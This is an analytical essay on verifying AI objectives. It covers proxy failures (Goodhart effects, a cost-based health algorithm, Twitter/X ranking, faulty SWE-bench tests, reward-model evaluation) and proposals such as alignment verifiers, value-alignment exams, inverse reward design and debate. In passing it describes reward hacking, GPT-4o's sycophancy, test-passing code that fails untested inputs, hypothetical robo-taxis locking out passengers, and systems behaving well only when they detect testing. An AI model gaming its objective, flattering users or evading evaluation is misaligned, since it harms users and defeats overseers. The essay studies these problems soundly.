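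The assumption about how low an attribute can fall is probably the least realistic. If well-being in the example could not drop below zero, the system would have to stop at *a* ≈ 31.6, for a total of 31.6. That is much worse than 100, but the loss is limited. Many real harms have a similar limit. For example, a person whom a feed makes miserable enough may close the account, which also ends the revenue.

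The result is also weaker when optimisation is limited, since a system that stopped at *a* = 5 would leave everyone better off. Another remedy is to forbid the system to change anything the proxy leaves out, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed, and in the example this rule would prevent any gain, because each unit of revenue reduces well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep improving the total if they replace the proxy often enough, choose the attributes that matter most at the time, and use a system that neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than they can react.

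### How much optimisation is too much

In the table, the proxy stops being useful at a definite point, but the usefulness of a real proxy depends largely on how often it is badly wrong. Suppose a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's real quality plus some error. Most errors are small, but one answer in 10,000 has a large error of up to 1,000 points, while real quality varies by only a few points. The best-scoring of ten answers will usually be a good one. Among a million answers, about 100 will have a large error, and the winner will almost certainly be one of those. Its real quality is likely to be about average, so the additional searching will have achieved nothing.

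If outstanding quality is more common than enormous error, the same search keeps finding better answers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this *benign Goodhart*. When large errors are relatively more common, the proxy becomes useless under strong optimisation (*weak Goodhart*). When they are more common still, further optimisation lowers the real quality (*strong Goodhart*). A developer can't tell which of these will happen from how well a proxy usually matches the true goal, because the outcome depends on rare, extreme cases.

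In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what a far more capable system might do with a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. In their model, the system knows its environment and chooses the policy that scores highest on this proxy for what people want. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold, set no higher than what a policy could achieve with no knowledge of the world or of people's preferences. They prove that, under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe would require the developer to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want.

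An imperfect objective is dangerous when the system pursuing it is highly competent. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random could do little harm because it would struggle even to get a code change accepted. A superintelligent agent that maximised a score based on power cuts and simulated tests could do a great deal of harm. Their model also implies that a system of intermediate ability can produce valuable results with the same imperfect objective.

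How far this applies to real systems depends on the model's assumptions. One is that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill would be much worse than doing nothing, which seems plausible for a system powerful enough to rearrange the world. Another is that the system maximises its proxy. Alex Turner would dispute this, because he argues that rewards shape a model without necessarily becoming its goal. Marklund and colleagues themselves note that most examples of reward hacking so far have been harmless, and that developers could usually fix the objective.

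### Health costs in place of health needs

An older case shows that a proxy can do a lot of harm even without a powerful optimiser. American health systems use commercial algorithms to decide which patients with complex conditions should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of people. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that prediction to measure how much care the patient needed.

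Less money is spent on Black patients, partly because they have less access to care, so the costs understated their needs. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5.

A better forecast of costs would not have removed the bias. Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs $10,000 of care next year. One gets all of it, while the other has trouble getting appointments and receives only $6,000 worth. A perfectly accurate forecast would rank the first patient well above the second.

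An auditor who re-ran the training would have confirmed that the algorithm learned to predict costs. Comparing its predictions with later bills could have shown that they were accurate, and attestation could have shown that hospitals were using the model the auditor examined. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with signs that patients' illnesses were not under control, which were not part of the objective.

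### What people engage with and what they want

In the invented feed, users regretted the post that the formula ranked highest. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar conflict on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

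Both sets depended on whom people followed, so comparing them could show the algorithm's effect beyond people's own choices of accounts. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis method in advance, which makes it harder to select only the striking results. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers varied for the most recent tweets.

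| Outcome | Algorithm compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

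Overall, people very slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it was apparently doing what Twitter had designed it to do.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) reports that the algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88 per cent, which is some further evidence that the ranking followed engagement. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the study measured engagement weeks after the tweets were posted, and a tweet that few people see will also collect few likes.

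No outsider could recompute these feeds. The zero-knowledge proofs that Kang and colleagues proposed, if Twitter had supplied them, would presumably have shown that the ranking model produced its scores as designed, but the political tweets would have expressed just as much anger. To learn that people did not want those tweets, an auditor would have had to ask them.

Milli and colleagues studied Twitter users at a single point in time, so their results can't show whether the effects last. Their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet they were shown, whereas people normally scroll past many. Other researchers changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on political hostility.

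More recently, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same network, now called X, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*. They asked 715 American users about their personal values in autumn 2024, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to each user. They measured agreement on a scale from −1 (exactly opposed) to 1 (identical). Posts from the accounts people followed agreed moderately with their values, at 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted were slightly opposed to the users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

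Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the explanation. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts to argue. Epstein and colleagues estimate that, in the code Twitter published in 2023, predicted replies counted up to 27 times as much as predicted likes. (CSMaP's figure was 54.) A user who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts to argue with. This remains a hypothesis because the study did not test the effect of changing the weight on replies.

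A chatbot can go wrong in much the same way. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, this was reward hacking if the training rewards, which included users' clicks, favoured the new version while users' interests favoured the old one. An auditor who re-ran the training with the declared rewards would have obtained the same model and found nothing wrong. A test against OpenAI's spec could have caught the problem, because the spec discouraged sycophancy.

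### Tests that reject correct programs

Clicks are a vague measure of what people want, and a programming test may seem much more objective. *SWE-bench Verified* is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to compare their models. Each comes from a real fault reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the faulty code, and must write a fix. The fix counts only if it passes two sets of hidden tests, which check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

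OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. In at least 59.4 per cent of the problems, the tests rejected correct solutions. For example, a test can require a function name that does not appear in the fault report.

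That is about 82 problems, so a programmer who fixed all 500 faults correctly, but differently from the original authors, might score only 83.6 per cent. The proportion of problems with faulty tests in the whole set is probably well below 59.4 per cent, because OpenAI chose to examine problems that were difficult for its model, and faulty tests can make a problem difficult.

Anyone could have re-run the tests on a company's submitted fixes and confirmed its score, but the score would still have been a poor measure of programming ability. In 2024, before publishing the set, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. The 500 problems in the set had passed this review. Human review evidently reduces such errors without eliminating them, and many of the rest were found only by auditing the models' failures.

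OpenAI also reports that the set is increasingly *contaminated*, meaning that problems or their solutions are in models' training data. This makes the faulty tests harder to notice. A model that has memorised the original fix may use the expected function name and pass a test that an equally skilled programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail, which raises the model's score for a reason unrelated to skill. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which presents its own runs on 484 of the problems.

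SWE-bench Verified measures models, but developers can also use tests like these as training rewards. A model trained on the faulty tests would lose reward for good solutions. Tests can also be too lenient. *Alignment via Generalization* describes a model that is asked to make a program faster and produces a sophisticated version that passes every supplied test but fails on an untested input. Optimising for an incomplete set of tests can produce this failure even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone.

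### When the criterion is the wanted result

Mathematics can be an exception. *Alignment via Generalization* points out that if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and the proof checker is sound, then the criterion and the desired outcome are the same thing, a valid proof. However strange the model's methods are or however hard it searches, it can only satisfy the checker by producing what the mathematician asked for, so greater ability is purely an advantage.

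This requires someone to have stated the right theorem, and Erdős's problem 124 showed that this isn't guaranteed. It also doesn't apply to every reward developers use in mathematical training. For instance, a model rewarded for the correct final number can get the reward even if its reasoning was faulty.

Driving is much further from the ideal. Without a formula for safe and comfortable driving, a developer might train a car to predict what human drivers do. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's *Alignment via Generalization* explains how this training could favour the more dangerous of two models. In an example with invented figures, an obstacle appears in one situation out of 10,000. Model A predicts ordinary driving slightly better than Model B, but when there is an obstacle ahead, it assigns a 50 per cent probability to hitting it, compared with 1 per cent for Model B.

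| | Loss in ordinary driving | Loss in a hazard | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.99997 |
| Model B | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.00990 |

Model A has the lower average loss, so a developer who followed the objective would choose it, and an auditor could confirm every number in the table. The formula −ln *p* gives a loss of only 0.69 for a 50 per cent chance of a crash, and hazards are so rare that this loss barely affects the average.

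### Training on the right objective

So far the trouble has come from an objective that leaves out or misstates what people want. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports two cases in which training on exactly what people wanted still didn't give the best result.

One of them concerned neural networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A missed case can lead to a death, while a false alarm is usually an inconvenience. Suppose a missed case is ethically 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious method is to train the network with a loss function that penalises missed cases 99 times as heavily. Autor and colleagues compared this with training a network on the ordinary, unweighted loss and applying the 99-to-1 ratio to its predictions afterwards. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which the first method was designed to minimise. The network trained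 without the weights did better at every stage of training and in every run. They found the same pattern with a different kind of network on a standard set of images.

Their explanation is that a network has two jobs, learning to recognise pneumonia and choosing what to report. The weights are right for choosing. If the true probability of pneumonia is *q*, the weighted loss is lowest when the network reports

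99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*).

The weighted loss turns a probability of 10 per cent into a report of about 92 per cent, 50 into 99.0 and 90 into 99.9. This errs on the side of caution, as doctors would want. But a network that learns to distinguish a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia from a 90 per cent chance changes its report by less than one percentage point, so the weighted loss gives it little reward for learning the difference. With the unweighted loss, the report moves from 50 to 90 per cent, and the reward is much greater. The adjustment for caution can be made after training.

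This result comes from two applications, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted losses have improved performance on other datasets. But it supports Turner's point that a good training signal need not look like the intended goal. It also complicates an audit. Suppose a hospital declares that its network treats a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An auditor who re-ran the training of the better network would find no such weighting, and might report that the hospital had not trained on its stated objective. To prevent that mistake, the hospital would have to declare both the loss it used in training and the adjustment it made afterwards.

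## Whether the correctness of an objective can itself be checked

People discovered most of these faulty objectives by comparing results with something the objective had left out, such as patients' health, readers' own answers or engineers' opinions of a fix. If somebody wrote that missing standard down precisely, an auditor could verify the objective against it, and checking outer alignment would become another comparison between two statements.

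### A definition that needs a perfect judge

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, made this idea exact. They begin with a function called an *alignment verifier*, written Rₐ. It takes a complete history of what happened in the world and returns 1 if the history is aligned with human interests and 0 if it is not. A reward function is then (ε, δ)-*aligned* with respect to Rₐ if, for every policy whose average reward is within ε of the best achievable,

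probability that Rₐ(history) = 1 ≥ 1 − δ.

For example, if ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, every policy within 0.1 points of the best must produce acceptable histories at least 99 per cent of the time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think earlier discussions of alignment implicitly set both numbers to zero, which means no optimal policy may ever lead to a catastrophe.

The word "every" matters because training might produce any of those policies. Suppose a fleet of self-driving taxis loses reward for accidents, driving below the speed limit and jerky movements. The cars might stop, let their passengers out, lock the doors and then drive around empty at exactly the speed limit. This would earn a nearly perfect score. The reward is therefore misaligned, even if another policy with an equally good score would take people where they want to go.

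The definition assumes that Rₐ already judges every history correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a developer who had Rₐ as a computer program could repair almost any reward *R* by replacing it with

*R* + *c*(Rₐ − 1),

where *c* is a very large number. If *c* is a million, an acceptable history keeps its reward and an unacceptable one loses a million points. The developer would hardly need to check the original reward. In practice, they say, people often have an intuitive notion of Rₐ that is hard to turn into a program. A developer who wrote one anyway might forget about passengers there too, and an auditor could then prove that the taxi reward was aligned with respect to a faulty Rₐ.

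A person could judge histories in place of the program. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that someone who watches a history in a simulator can tell whether it is acceptable. The number of histories to watch is calculated in the same way as the number of training segments to sample. If a policy produces unacceptable histories more than a fraction δ of the time, the probability that ln(1/ν)/δ random histories are all acceptable is at most ν. For δ = 0.01 and ν = 0.05, 300 histories are enough.

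That is a practical number, but the result covers only the policy in the simulator. It does not show that the reward function is correct, because another policy with a similar score might behave terribly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also set aside harms that the simulator does not represent, such as unrest among drivers who lose their jobs to well-designed self-driving cars. They regard these as dangers of technology in general. This is a reasonable limit on what engineers must answer for, but an approved system can still have results that people do not want.

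People can also misjudge what they see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a chatbot that is rewarded for making people happy and discovers that less intelligent people tend to be happier. Over the years, its conversations lower people's intelligence. If the simulator does not record intelligence, the person watching it will see a contented population and approve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "the matrix problem", after the film, and leave it unsolved. They think a reliable human judge can probably be found only for narrowly defined applications.

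### A driving test for values

Most people could not write down Rₐ, but they can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn such preferences into a short exam for a robot, which it compares to a driving test.

They treat the person's own reward function as correct by definition, whether or not the person can state it. The robot is ε-aligned if, from every starting point, its behaviour earns within ε of the maximum possible reward under that function. They also assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In one of their examples, a robot crosses a small island divided into squares. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each square of land and 50 for each square of water.

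Each question offers the robot two routes, and its answer limits what its weights can be. Suppose one route crosses four squares of land, and another crosses two squares of land and one of water before reaching the same goal. If *g* is the robot's weight for land and *w* its weight for water, a robot that prefers the dry route must satisfy

4*g* > 2*g* + *w*, or 2*g* > *w*.

The person's weights satisfy this, because −2 is greater than −50. A robot that counts water as −20 will also pass, which is the right result if its weights lead to the same behaviour. The exam therefore does not need to determine the robot's exact reward. On the island, two questions were enough to prove alignment for any robot that met the assumptions. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering further on land, and the other that it preferred land to water.

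The assumptions are strong. The robot must consistently maximise some reward, calculated from the same features as the person's, and its answers must reflect that reward. Brown and colleagues prove that, without such assumptions, nobody can establish exact alignment by watching a finite number of actions. For example, a robot that chooses among four directions at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of making ten correct moves in a row. Watching for a longer run of correct moves lowers that chance, but never to zero.

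Brown and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator, first using a program with a known reward function in place of the human. The best exams correctly classified every candidate reward, and one of them needed only six questions, chosen from 100 comparisons that the program had answered. A candidate counted as aligned if it agreed with the known reward on a much larger set of comparisons, drawn from more than 1,000. The perfect score therefore means that six questions predicted the result of a much longer exam.

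The researchers then ran a pilot study with their own preferences, the only experiment to use real human preferences, and accuracy fell to 72 per cent. Guessing would have scored roughly 50, because they had tried to make about half the candidates aligned. Unlike in the other experiments, there was no known reward to compare the results with, so they looked at the route each candidate would choose and called the candidate aligned if the route looked reasonable. They describe this procedure as "unjustified", because a reward can produce one sensible route and still be wrong in situations that a sensible driver rarely gets into.

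The exam can't test for a feature that is missing from its list. Questions about speed, smoothness and accidents would not reveal that a taxi's objective gives no weight to passengers. Brown and colleagues reply that a neural network can learn complicated features, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's choices and then ask for more information. This would help only if one of the comparisons happened to involve passengers, because otherwise the robot would see no choice that its features failed to explain.

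Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments are enough to check a robot's approximate alignment across infinitely many others with the same possible states, provided the tester knows the correct reward, can build any test environment and can see the robot's entire policy in each one. The number of tests is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to checking an objective.

### Reading the objective inside the model

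Brown and colleagues' exam and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' test both rely on behaviour, the first on a robot's choices and the second on what it does in a simulator. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that behavioural tests provide no information about behaviour outside the situations they cover. Two systems with different goals might also behave identically in all those situations.

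Some alignment researchers would therefore like to look for goals inside the system. In an idealised version, an overseer can detect every objective a system forms, in training or in use, before the system has time to achieve it. The overseer works out what would happen if the system succeeded and decides whether the outcome would be good, bad or irreversibly bad. The overseer then shuts down or retrains any system with an unacceptable objective. This would catch a system that behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

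Nobody has perfect tools for finding the goal a model has learned. In the AuditBench experiments, tools that examined a model's internal activity found hidden behaviour less often than the best ways of questioning it. But if perfect tools existed and found the objective "users report being satisfied" in a chatbot, the overseer would know the learned goal and could check it against the developer's statement.

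To evaluate the objective, the overseer has to forecast what would happen if a system pursued it and judge whether that outcome would be good. A very capable system might satisfy users by helping them, or it might find a way to make them report satisfaction whatever they felt. A forecast could show people smiling without showing that something was forcing them to smile. Even with a perfect forecast, the overseer would still have to judge the outcome. The idealised proposal assumes that the overseer can do this accurately, so its standard is the overseer's judgement, just as the earlier definition's standard was Rₐ.

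A more cautious overseer could permit only objectives simple enough to understand and approve, and shut down any system whose objective is hard to evaluate. This would rule out many useful systems, but it might still be worthwhile for tasks with simple goals, where there is less to forecast and there are fewer ways to misunderstand the result.

### Looking for contradictions and gaps

Some faults in a stated objective can be found without a complete account of what people want. For example, a document that requires two incompatible things is faulty whatever its readers value. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such faults. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, picked 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that forced a choice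 between the two values in each pair. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, then measured how widely the scores varied. Among more than 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

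Zhang and colleagues then tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's spec, with three language models as judges. Where the five models disagreed most, a majority of the judges found a problem with all five answers in 9.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.7 per cent where the models disagreed least. If five very different answers all break the spec, perhaps no answer could have satisfied it. But the models might instead share a fault, so the researchers also read examples to find out what had gone wrong.

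In some examples, the spec told the model both to assume good intentions and to withhold potentially dangerous information, although the information had legitimate research uses. In others, it gave too little guidance. When someone in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others only refused, but the judges considered all five answers equally compliant.

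The judges also often disagreed with one another, and any two reached the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of answers. In one case, a user asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that leaving out well-established theories on purpose was itself inaccurate. Both readings seem defensible, which suggests that the spec's wording is at fault. The disagreement also makes any single rate of adherence to the spec harder to interpret, since the rate depends partly on the judge.

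A developer can reduce this kind of ambiguity. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two techniques from American law. One gives models instructions based on the principles that courts use to interpret statutes, and the other repeatedly rewrites rules to make them less ambiguous. Both made interpretation more consistent in early experiments. However, a clear rule can still be the wrong one, such as a rule that tells a chatbot to recommend its maker's products in every answer.

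Stress tests are also more likely to find conflicts between the values in a document than to find a missing value. Zhang and colleagues had a long list of values to draw on, but it came from one company's models. If all the models' answers omit the same consideration, they may agree, and the omission may go unnoticed. The invented feed's formula, which counts a reply ten times as much as a like, would pass a search for internal faults because it has no contradictions or ambiguous words and gives every possible post a score, but readers would still regret the post it ranks first.

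### Comparing a reward model with people

When the objective is a reward model, people can check it by ranking new pairs of answers and counting how often it agrees with them. *DualEval* (2026) did this for two reward models. The better one chose the same answer as people in 74 per cent of programming pairs and 88 per cent of mathematics pairs. The other did so in 57 and 71 per cent, and random choice would agree in 50 per cent. These figures exclude pairs that people called a tie, so they do not show what the reward models did when people had no clear preference.

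This does check the objective, because the standard comes from people and not from the developer's statement. But a reward model that passes can still be a poor choice for training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on questions with four candidate answers, mostly to see whether they could pick out the correct one. Across 113 reward models, the scores correlated strongly (0.87) with how useful each model was for choosing the best of 16 ready-made answers.

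The scores were much less informative about training. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models and found that, above a fairly low score, higher-scoring reward models did not produce noticeably better chatbots. Some high scorers produced worse ones, especially when the reward model and the chatbot were built from different underlying models. They conclude that a good score is necessary but "not sufficient". An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

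*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. The table shows how often each model chose correctly on three standard tests, and what share of its correct choices rested on bad reasons.

| Test | Qwen3-14B: correct | RRM-32B: correct | Qwen3-14B: bad reasons | RRM-32B: bad reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
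| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The two models make the correct choice at almost the same rate. But when Lai and colleagues used each to train a copy of the same small chatbot, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the other's performance collapsed. Both chatbots' rewards rose steadily throughout.

One of their examples suggests why. A user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. A reward model that favours bullet points will choose the sympathetic answer, as people do. But a chatbot in training can produce answers outside the comparison, and it may learn to add bullet points without the sympathy. Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to give good reasons as well as correct choices, and they report consistent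 gains in the chatbots trained with them. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which reasons were bad. The collapse of one chatbot does not depend on those judgments, however, and it shows that two objectives can agree with people about equally often and still have very different effects when a system optimises them.

### Ruling out a known flaw

An auditor can also ask whether an objective has one particular fault. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) reports that researchers found major flaws in hand-written rewards for self-driving cars and proposed eight sanity checks for them. A simple check of this kind is to calculate how much danger a reward would tolerate. Suppose a car earns 1 point for a completed trip, loses 20 for a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. If it crashes with probability *p*, it does better by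 driving whenever

(1 − *p*) − 20*p* > 0.

This holds for any *p* below 1 in 21, so the reward favours driving even if nearly one trip in 21 ends in a crash. That rate is obviously far too high, and a developer can fix the reward with a larger penalty.

The calculation settles its question. Apollo Research plans a much harder check of the same type, to find out whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion. But such checks can only test for flaws that somebody has already thought of. The larger penalty would not stop the car from locking out its passengers, and a training run that never rewarded subversion might still have rewarded flattery.

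A single bad result is enough to show that an objective is wrong, if people agree that the result is bad. To show that an objective is complete, an auditor would have to compare it with a complete list of what people want. If that list existed, the developer could have used it as the objective.

### Objectives that a system treats as evidence

Perhaps nobody has to produce the complete list if a system knows that its instructions are incomplete. *Inverse reward design* is a method in which the system treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, and not as the goal itself. It asks which true goals would have led a sensible designer to write this reward, given the situations the designer had in mind:

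P(true goal | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true goal, design situations) × P(true goal).

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on paths and grass, and writes a reward that deducts 1 point for each metre of path and 3 for each metre of grass. The robot then reaches a strip of wet cement. The written reward deducts nothing for wet cement, so a robot that followed it literally would walk across. But the tests included no cement, so the designer would have written the same reward whether cement mattered or not. The missing deduction is therefore no evidence that crossing is harmless. If the robot estimates a 5 per cent chance that ruining the cement should carry a 200-point deduction, it expects to lose 10 points by crossing. It should go round if doing so would lose only 4.

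This improves on a fixed objective, since the designer never had to mention cement. However, the robot must be able to tell cement from a path, and somebody had to give it a reasonable idea of how bad unfamiliar things might be. If it had put the chance of damage at 1 per cent, it would have crossed, and if it had put the chance high for everything unfamiliar, it would hardly move. An auditor could verify that the robot carried out the declared calculation, but the question of whether the objective is right would then become whether the starting probabilities are right.

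An *assistance game* extends the idea by letting the robot keep learning from a person. As Brown and colleagues describe it, the person and the robot both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. This gives the robot a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because a person who reaches for the off switch is probably revealing something about the reward.

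To learn this way, the robot needs an account of how people's actions relate to their wishes. Someone who eats a whole packet of biscuits may want biscuits, or may be trying and failing to stop. A robot that assumes people always do what is best for them will conclude that it should buy more biscuits. If the person's real goal is not among the possibilities the robot considers, further evidence can make it more confident in a wrong goal. Brown and colleagues add that this kind of research aims for the robot to reach the right values eventually, but provides no way to check whether it has.

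Developers could also help people judge better. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions in front of a human judge. One might defend a proposed spec while the second looks for a situation in which following it would lead to something the judge would reject. The judge only has to recognise the problem when the second system describes the empty taxis, rather than imagine them unaided. Debate could find many omissions that a developer would miss, and nobody has to write down Rₐ.

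A judge who hears no convincing objection learns something from this only if the critic was able to find one and was trying to. The judge also has to distinguish a sound argument from one that is only persuasive. In the case of the chatbot that makes people less intelligent, debate would help if the critic noticed the decline and could prove it. Otherwise the defender could point to the happy users and would probably convince the judge.

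### When people want different things

The discussion so far has been about systems for which the wishes of one person or group settle what the objective should be. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no such person or group, and its developer usually relies on hired raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should ask whether the raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

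Decades of survey research show that people's answers don't always reflect settled opinions. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that on some issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost random answers. Some people make up an opinion on the spot, and the wording of the question can influence it. People choose differently when they hear of a 90 per cent survival rate than when they hear of a 10 per cent death rate, although the two are the same. Raters may also interpret the same question differently from one another. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting.

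Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent raters were in two datasets. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that a developer's choice of whom to count can change the objective considerably, and that a reward model can match its raters' judgments without matching anybody's settled opinion. It does not show that the remaining raters were right.

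The remedy for disagreement among raters depends on its cause. If raters understood "helpful" differently, the developer can ask a clearer question. If they have no opinion, the developer can give their answers less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some raters will still disagree after these changes because they value different things.

If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another, the standard formula for a reward model gives the preferred answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The lead is the same whether all the raters found the choice difficult or 60 per cent felt strongly one way and 40 per cent felt just as strongly the other way. The difference matters because raters who found the choice difficult wouldn't much mind which answer the chatbot gave, whereas if they were strongly divided, at least 40 per cent would object to either answer.

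Sometimes no objective can agree with the majority on every choice. For example, three equally large groups of readers could rank three ways of ordering a feed so that a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newest posts | Friends' posts | Popular posts |
| 2 | Friends' posts | Popular posts | Newest posts |
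| 3 | Popular posts | Newest posts | Friends' posts |

Two thirds of the readers prefer a feed of the newest posts to one of friends' posts, two thirds prefer friends' posts to popular ones, and two thirds prefer popular posts to the newest. A reward function has to give each feed a number, and whichever feed gets the highest, two thirds of the readers prefer the same alternative to it. Each reader's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so they give an auditor no group ranking to compare the reward with.

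The company could settle this case by letting each reader choose a feed. Leaving the choice to individuals is harder when one person's choice affects others. All the OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec tells models to present views from across the range of opinion. Some people would want the essay available to anyone who asks, and others would worry about the children of those who believed it. A developer could ask a representative sample of the public and promise to follow the majority, and an auditor could verify that the developer counted the votes correctly. But the auditor could not determine from those votes whether the majority should decide, or whether people in other countries should have been asked.

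## What outsiders gain from a verified statement

An accurate account of what a developer wants its chatbot to do helps people decide whether to use it, even though nobody can certify that the objective is the right one. Chan gives the example of parents who read in a spec how a model should behave with children. If they dislike the described behavior, they can choose another model or add safeguards. If the spec is false, they may trust a model that doesn't follow it or avoid one that would have suited them.

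People with different goals can use the same true statement. A customer who already uses a company's products may not mind a chatbot that openly recommends them, but someone comparing suppliers might. The company doesn't have to decide which of them is right.

Critics need an accurate statement too. If they know the invented feed's formula, they can work out that lowering the weight on replies would put the useful guide above the taunt, and campaign for that change. But if the company was already using a lower weight and secretly boosting taunts, it could lower the stated weight in response to the campaign without changing the feed. Chan similarly argues that a developer might respond to public criticism of a spec by changing the document but not the model.

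In late 2025 most developers had published little for critics to examine. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies and found no detailed specification from six of them: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's specification ran to about 28,000 words. Anthropic's public constitution was still the 2023 version, which had 58 principles in about 1,200 words and left the model to balance them when they conflicted. Anthropic has since published a much more detailed one.

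### What European law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure from companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The May 2024 text of *Annex XI* lists what a model's technical documentation must contain, including "what the model is designed to optimise for", the training methods, and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. Developers must provide this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Users and critics may never see the documentation.

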